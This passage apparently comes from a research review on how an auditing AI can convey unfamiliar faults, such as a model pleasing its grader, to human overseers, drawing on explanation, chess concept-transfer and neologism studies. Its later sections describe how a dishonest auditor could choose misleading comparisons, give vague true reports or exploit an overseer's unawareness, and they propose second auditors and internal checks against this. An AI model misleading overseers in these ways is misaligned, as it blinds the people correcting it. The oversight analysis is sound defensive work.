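The first property matters most for an overseer who sees nothing odd, because the AI can raise a possibility that the overseer would never ask about. Kim and colleagues offer a proposal and hypothetical examples but no experiment. They warn that such conversations will be hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method, so no two conversations are the same. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the same difficulty and adds that a model's fluent explanation may not reflect how it reached its output.

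Kim and colleagues also say that the approach depends on a cooperative model, and that inspecting a model's internals directly may be better for high-stakes safety work. In the training example, the auditing AI is explaining a different model, so the auditor is the one that has to cooperate. A dishonest auditor could use its map of the overseer's knowledge to work out which faults the overseer would miss.

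*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler record, in which an AI remembers its past interactions with a user and estimates which parts of its knowledge would be new to them. The AI could easily overestimate what the user understands, because they may have heard about something once without understanding it.

*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) built and tested an explicit map of what a user knows, but for simulated users. Its purpose was to measure how well AI assistants adapt their explanations to people with different levels of knowledge. The program divides a topic into concepts and records which ones a person must understand before others. It labels each concept as one that the simulated user is unaware of, is struggling with, partly understands or knows well. A simulated user can't mention a concept they are unaware of, just as an overseer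 who lacks the concept of grader-pleasing can't ask about it.

The map changes after each assistant reply. Naming a concept moves a user from "unaware" to "struggling", but naming it again has no further effect. The user progresses further only if the assistant explains the concept well. They make little progress on a concept until they understand the ones it depends on, and they learn less when a reply contains too much that is new.

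Lee and colleagues compared the simulation with 705 conversations in which people worked on mathematics problems or asked questions about professional subjects. The assistants being compared used different language models or different ways of explaining. When people's results with two assistants differed by more than a negligible amount, the simulation favored the same one 73–74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In further simulated conversations with nine language models, DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was best for advanced users.

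This is evidence that a map of a person's knowledge can help predict which explanations suit which groups of people, but not that an AI can work out the map for a particular person. The program sets what each simulated user knows at the start, whereas an auditing AI would have to infer this from the overseer's behaviour. The program also takes its concepts from a reference answer that covers the topic, and nobody has written one for a newly discovered fault.

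### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it can detect | What it costs the overseer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working back from a question or action | A fact that the overseer's plan overlooks | Almost nothing | The overseer asks nothing, or acts before the AI can respond |
| Predicting from earlier answers | Weakness in a concept the AI has asked about before | Answering the earlier questions | The fault is new |
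| Asking for a restatement | Missed or reversed content | Writing a short reply | The overseer paraphrases without understanding |
| Asking for a prediction or plan | Whether the overseer can apply the warning | More thought and writing | The overseer leaves out something they know, or is right for the wrong reason |
| Offering likely misreadings | Which expected mistake the overseer has made | Reading and choosing an answer | The mistake is not on the list, or the list gives the answer away |
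| Keeping a running map | Gaps in related concepts over time | Regular conversation with the AI | Early errors affect later warnings |

The methods work best together. An AI could use earlier answers to decide which warnings an overseer is likely to misread, and ask a question only about those. Developers already have little time for extra checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers and found that 69% thought line-by-line review could not keep up with code written by AI agents. But 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and an AI could ask its questions at those points. If it asked at every approval, people would probably start clicking through the questions as they do with other requests.

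The earlier loss figures give a rough idea of when a question is worthwhile. After a warning, an overseer who is unaware of grader-pleasing and repairs the script incurs an average loss of 21, compared with 5 for halting the run. A question that led half of such overseers to halt would save 8 per warning, which is eight times the loss assigned to repairing a script. If only one overseer in ten were unaware, the average saving would fall to 0.8, and the AI should ask only if answering took less effort than the repair.

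All these methods compare the overseer's understanding with the AI's, so they can mislead when the AI is the one missing a concept. If an overseer knows about a fault that the AI doesn't, the AI may take their sensible plan for a mistake. Open-ended questions are safer than multiple choice because they let the overseer give an answer that the AI did not expect. The AI could pass such answers to another person instead of marking them wrong.

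If neither the system nor its overseer has thought of the true fault, their answers will agree and the check will find nothing. At the cancer centre in Tyler, a quiz based on everything the manufacturer knew about the radiation machine would not have mentioned the possibility of an operator typing too fast.

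## How can the missing alternatives be supplied, and does it work?

An AI that knows which alternative its overseer lacks can name it, describe it using concepts the overseer already has, or teach a new concept. Each option requires the overseer to learn more than the one before. Researchers have tested all three in experiments involving advice about exercise, mazes, video games and chess, but not on warnings.

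### Naming the alternative

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn more from an AI's advice if it mentions the choice they would probably have made themselves. Participants picked the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. Natalie, for example, is 62, gets little exercise, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. In a one-sided explanation, it lists everything in favour of pilates. In a contrastive explanation, it says that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

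Resistance training is the predicted foil here. To predict it, Buçinca and colleagues first collected choices that laypeople made without help. They scored each exercise by a weighted sum of how well it fitted a character's fitness, goals and preferences. They derived one set of weights from the laypeople's choices and another from the choices of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. The foil is the exercise, other than the AI's suggestion, that scores highest under the laypeople's weights.

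This is how it might work for Natalie, with invented numbers and only two criteria:

| | Fit for building muscle | Fit for flexibility | Score with laypeople's weights (2 and 1) | Score with the expert's weights (1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilates | 0.4 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Resistance training | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The laypeople give muscle twice as much weight as flexibility, so resistance training ranks first under their weighting and becomes the foil. The system then compares the two exercises on each criterion to find where each one is better, and a language model writes this up as a short explanation.

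In the experiment, 628 people each chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 characters in one of five conditions, and finally for five more without help, to measure what they had learned. The researchers planned for the AI to be right about 10 of the 14 characters and wrong about the other four.

| Condition | Later accuracy without help | How often people followed the AI when it was wrong |
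|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Comparison with the person's own choice, after they had made it | 43% | 59% |
| Comparison with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from comparisons with a predicted foil than from one-sided explanations. The benefit was small, at 8 percentage points on a five-question test, or less than half a question. Results measured against the group without AI are less reliable, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who performed close to chance from the groups with AI but not from the group without it.

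It is less clear that predicting the foil mattered. The predicted foil did 6 points better than the random one, but the adjusted p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise suited each character to some extent, so it was still worth considering. They predicted the same foil for everyone, although laypeople's choices varied a lot, and think that personal predictions might work better. But people whose own choice served as the foil did not learn more than people who saw a predicted one. This makes a large gain from better predictions seem less likely, although these people also saw the comparison later, after they had decided.

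Everyone in the experiment could choose resistance training from a menu, so naming it only drew their attention to it. In the training example, the predicted foil would be a scoring bug, and ruling that out would not tell the overseer what the fault was.

### When a comparison makes an explanation harder to use

Comparisons don't always help. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022), people predicted how a character would move through a maze. They first memorised the rule followed by another character, Alice, who moved up if her vertical position was below 10, moved down otherwise, and stayed put if something was in the way. For each prediction they used a decision tree, a diagram of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. Complete trees always ended in an action, such as "right", while contrastive trees gave an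 action only where the character differed from Alice and otherwise ended in "same as Alice".

The 51 participants answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete one was smaller. They also rated small complete trees as easier. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types, and the contrastive trees were never significantly better on any measure, even when they had only about half as many end points. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have taken extra effort. They expect contrastive explanations to do better when a complete explanation would be too large to understand. The results may not apply to everyone, because another 36 people failed the practice questions and were excluded.

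One experiment tested what people learned, while the other mainly tested how quickly they answered. The exercise study gave a comparison alongside a definite recommendation, whereas the maze study replaced part of the answer with a comparison, so people had to work out that part from memory. A warning that said only "this is more serious than a scoring bug" would have the same weakness as the contrastive trees. A better warning would describe the fault fully and then explain how it differs from a bug.

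### Building the alternative from familiar concepts

A fault is hard to describe fully to someone who has no concept of it. *Bridging the Gap*, a paper on explaining an AI's decisions in its user's own terms, offers a way to find out which familiar concepts would be enough. The user lists conditions they think matter and supplies examples, and the system learns to recognise each condition.

One of its examples comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The AI plans to jump over a skull, and a user asks why the character doesn't just walk left. The system can tell that walking left would fail, but it needs a reason that the user will understand. It finds one by elimination:

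1. It lists the user's conditions that do not hold at the point where the move fails.
2. It looks at other points in the game where the same move succeeds.
3. It crosses out any condition that does not hold at one of those points either, since the move evidently doesn't require it.
4. It gives the user a condition that remains, such as "there is no skull on the left". If none remain, it reports that the user's list is incomplete.

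The same method could explain why repairing the script won't save the training run. Suppose the overseer thinks that a repair works if the script has a bug and the training tasks contain no errors. Both conditions hold in this run, so neither can explain why the repair would fail, and the system reports that the list of conditions is incomplete. The overseer then adds the condition that human experts agree with the high scores, which held in every past run that a repair fixed. The auditing AI can then explain that repairs work only when experts agree with the scores, and that in this run they don't.

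Elimination can also leave a condition that has nothing to do with the failure, because a condition that holds almost everywhere is rarely ruled out. The system therefore estimates how likely each remaining condition is to be the right one. For one failed move in the game, it found the right condition but gave it a probability of only 51% because that condition was so common. According to *Bridging the Gap*, explanations based on a user's own concepts can also easily reinforce what the user already believes.

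Of 20 graduate students, 19 preferred being told which condition was missing to being told only which move had failed. In another test, students played the puzzle game with the switch and the box. After an impossible move, 23 of them read which condition was missing, while 25 saw a picture that highlighted the parts of the screen an AI player would focus on. The first group finished the game in 44 seconds on average and the second in 134. The picture was a weak comparison because it showed players where to look but not what was wrong. Still, the result suggests that people can quickly use an explanation that names a missing condition in familiar words.

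### Rewriting the warning

The auditing AI's original warning was "The model's scores are rising for the wrong reason." It could instead use concepts that the overseer already has:

> The model's scores are rising, but its answers aren't getting better. If a bug in the scoring script were the cause, recalculating the scores by hand would lower them, but the 200 I recalculated stayed the same. The grader is giving higher scores to answers that human experts rate no higher than before, and repairing the script won't change this. I recommend stopping the run and changing what the grader rewards before retraining the model.

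This version tells the overseer what they would see if there were a scoring bug, what the AI saw instead, and why they need to do something different. It leaves out the term "grader-pleasing", but the AI could add it at the end so the overseer recognises it next time. The overseer can check the main claims by recalculating some scores and asking an expert to mark some answers.

The extra length would probably be worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, when the model was pleasing its grader, repairing the script led to a loss of 101 and halting the run led to a loss of 5. If the longer warning persuaded just one in ten overseers to halt the run instead of repairing the script, it would reduce the average loss from this fault by 9.6.

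Nobody appears to have tested such a warning on people who oversee AI training. The closest evidence comes from a study by Xuan and colleagues. Readers did best when a chatbot told them what one explanation could not show and also gave them another that could answer their question. They were answering questions about credit scores, and their answers had no consequences.

The rewritten warning also describes only one form of the fault. Suppose the next model learns to please its grader by sounding confident, and this impresses human experts too. The experts' marks would rise along with the grader's scores, so an overseer who had learned only to compare the two would think the model was improving. To recognise this form of the fault, the overseer would need the general idea that a model can pursue its grader's approval instead of doing the task.

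### Teaching chess grandmasters a machine's concepts

The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that the self-taught program AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

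They looked for these concepts by comparing the moves AlphaZero chose with moves it rejected. They started from positions where two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero considers many possible sequences of moves before it plays, and its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. Let z⁺ₜ be this activity at step t of the sequence it prefers, and z⁻ₜ the activity at step t of a worse one. Schut and colleagues searched for another list of numbers, v, such that

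v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Many lists satisfy this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. Such a list represents something consistently more present in the preferred sequence. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

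Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
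- **Novelty.** They checked whether they could reconstruct the concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than two in every hundred candidates passed both filters.

The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

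| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before studying the solutions | New puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

The concepts could be subtle. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero put it on the same square one move later, after using it to provoke an opposing pawn into advancing. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the general idea behind this and similar puzzles, but admit their description may not capture it fully. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles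 to two of four.

The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may therefore have learned a more general lesson, such as looking for moves that seem unnatural. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely with players who already look for such moves. The test with the earlier version of AlphaZero did include a comparison, and that version learned faster from examples of a concept than from random positions.

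An overseer could learn about grader-pleasing in a similar way. They would study past runs in which a scoring bug or a grader-pleasing model had raised the scores, then try to tell the two apart in new runs, which would directly test whether they had the concept. Developers could create extra examples by giving graders a known bias, as Wang and colleagues did. But there may be only one example of a fault that the AI has just discovered.

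The grandmasters were also unusually well prepared to learn. Schut and colleagues chose them because a new chess concept might be just within their reach. They suggest that other people may need to be taught differently. They also suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. An overseer could similarly propose a repair and ask the auditing AI what would happen next.

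### New words for machine concepts

People who have learned a concept from examples still need a way to refer to it. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for inventing words for machine concepts, think familiar words can mislead. When researchers at OpenAI found part of a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it the "sentiment neuron". This name makes it easy to assume that the network's concept is the same as ours, whereas a new word would remind us that it probably isn't. People can also combine new words with existing ones. Once they have a word for a model's concept of a good answer, they can ask for an answer that is good in that sense but also short.

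Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept with the words they already have, but say that the descriptions would be long and awkward, as if we had to explain what a house was each time we mentioned one. An overseer would find a new word useful for a fault that they see every month, though a paragraph is enough for one that they see only once.

Their method also gives the model a new word with its own embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word. Hewitt and colleagues use the new word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and pair each request with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts the new embedding until the model is more likely to give the first kind of answer than the second. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before when a request doesn't include the word.

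They tried this on one of the model's own concepts. They asked Google's Gemma model to score its answers, then trained a new word on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in the new word's sense, Gemma later scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. In one of the "extremely not" good answers, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The word helped people learn something about what the model considered a bad answer.

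A model can sometimes define a word that it has learned this way. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and asked Gemma what they meant. To test a definition, they put it into the request in place of the word and measured how much of the intended change in behaviour it produced:

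share of the change = (score with the definition − normal score) / (score of the training examples − normal score)

The new words produced 92% of the change on average, and Gemma's long definitions produced 83%. The first synonym Gemma suggested produced only 25%. Results for the definitions varied widely. For a word that made Gemma say "like" much more often, the word itself produced 103% of the change, but the long definition produced only 32%.

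Some of the synonyms worked for no reason a person could see. In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a single-sentence answer. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked Gemma to "give me a lack answer", which cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

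So a definition can work well on a model even if a person learns almost nothing from it. The test had no human readers, and the researchers had chosen all seven concepts, so they knew what the definitions were supposed to mean. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, adds that nobody yet knows under what conditions models can describe what they have learned. To test whether a definition of grader-pleasing would help an overseer, developers would have to give it to people and see whether they could pick out the right runs.

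### When the sender chooses the alternatives

Whoever supplies the alternatives also influences which one seems best. In the exercise study, when the AI suggested the wrong exercise, the foil was always an even worse one. The comparisons helped people learn, but didn't protect them from bad advice. People followed the wrong suggestion 58% of the time, whether it came with a predicted foil or a one-sided explanation. Across all the groups with AI, people chose correctly 14% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 29% for people who considered the same characters without AI.

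A sender could deliberately choose a worse foil, as Buçinca and colleagues did, without lying. Suppose an auditing AI wants a training run to continue. It could compare a scoring bug with sabotage by an employee and truthfully report that it had found no evidence of sabotage. An overseer who had been worried about sabotage might then be relieved to have only a script to repair. The AI could also list several kinds of scoring bug separately, since people judge a cause more important when it is split into parts.

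Economists have studied when it pays a sender to leave someone unaware. Erkut Ozbay (2007), in *Unawareness and Strategic Announcements in Games with Uncertainty*, models an informed speaker who decides which possibilities to mention to someone about to make a decision. Emel Filiz-Ozbay (2012), in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, considers an insurer who knows about risks that a customer has never thought of. The insurer chooses which of them to mention in the contract, and in some equilibria it deliberately leaves some out. (An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither side would gain by acting differently.)

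Suppose, for example, that an auditing AI's training gives it 1 point whenever a run finishes on schedule and 0 points when the overseer halts it. The model in the current run is pleasing its grader:

| What the AI reports | Score if the overseer has the concept | Score if the overseer lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| "The scores are rising for the wrong reason." | 0, because they ask questions and halt the run | 1, because they repair the script and continue |
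| The full warning, with the alternative explained | 0, because they halt the run | 0, because they halt the run |

Both reports are true. The vague one scores better only when the overseer is unaware of grader-pleasing, so training with these scores would favour vague reports to the overseers who most need an explanation.

People don't always take advantage of a reader's unawareness. In Li and Schipper's experiment, most sellers told unaware buyers about the extra feature, although they would have earned more by staying silent. But those sellers were students playing 16 rounds, and it would be risky to expect the same restraint from a system trained on its score for thousands of rounds.

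### Checking the sender's comparison

An overseer could write down their own explanation before seeing the AI's, so that the AI's comparison at least isn't the first one they consider. Earlier research that Buçinca and colleagues cite found that people were less likely to follow wrong advice if they had already made a decision. But in the exercise study, people who chose first still followed wrong advice 59% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the AI was more persuasive because it explained why each person's own choice was worse. The people who chose first also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw a predicted foil before deciding.

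Developers could also prevent the AI from choosing a foil that suits it. Someone else could keep a list of known faults, and a program could pick one at random for the AI to compare with the fault it had found. In the exercise study, people learned from random foils, though somewhat less than from predicted ones. However, the list would contain only known faults, and comparisons with irrelevant ones would waste the overseer's time. Buçinca and colleagues expect random foils to do worse in medicine, where most treatments on a list would obviously be wrong for a given patient.

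Alternatives can also come from the AI's second-best prediction, or from a second opinion given by another AI or other people. This second source has more evidence behind it, although none of it concerns warnings. Buçinca and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal, Lu and others in which people who also saw one of these alternatives were sometimes less likely to follow wrong advice. In another study they cite, people checking facts relied less on a language model's wrong verdicts when they saw evidence both for and against a claim. A second alternative may need to be a strong option to have this effect, which would explain why a foil that was worse than the AI's wrong suggestion didn't help people in the exercise study.

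Competition might give senders a reason to mention more. In Filiz-Ozbay's insurance setting, competition between insurers who know about the same risks tends to make customers aware of more of those risks, because an insurer can win business by pointing out one that a rival left out. A developer could reward a second auditing AI for finding a fault that the first left out.

A second auditor helps only if it notices different things from the first. Suppose each auditor overlooks the true fault in 30% of runs. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook it in 9% of runs. If they are copies of the same model and always make the same mistakes, both overlook it in 30%, and their agreement may make the overseer more confident. The second auditor should inspect the run before reading the first one's report, so that the alternatives listed there don't limit its search.

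Kim and colleagues' approach relies on a cooperative model, and they concede that a conversation with a deceptive one could miss important behaviour. For deceptive models they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers would change parts of a model's internal activity while asking it to explain the effects, then compare its explanations with what they could see inside it. They liken this to an interrogation in which investigators can immediately check a suspect's claims against physical evidence. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent through every change. They also suggest asking the model, after a conversation, for a written summary that other people could examine and correct.

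Kim and colleagues have not tested the surgery. If it works, it could reveal that an auditing AI has a concept of grader-pleasing but leaves it out of its reports. It would not help if the AI had never formed the concept, because its explanations and its internal activity would then match.
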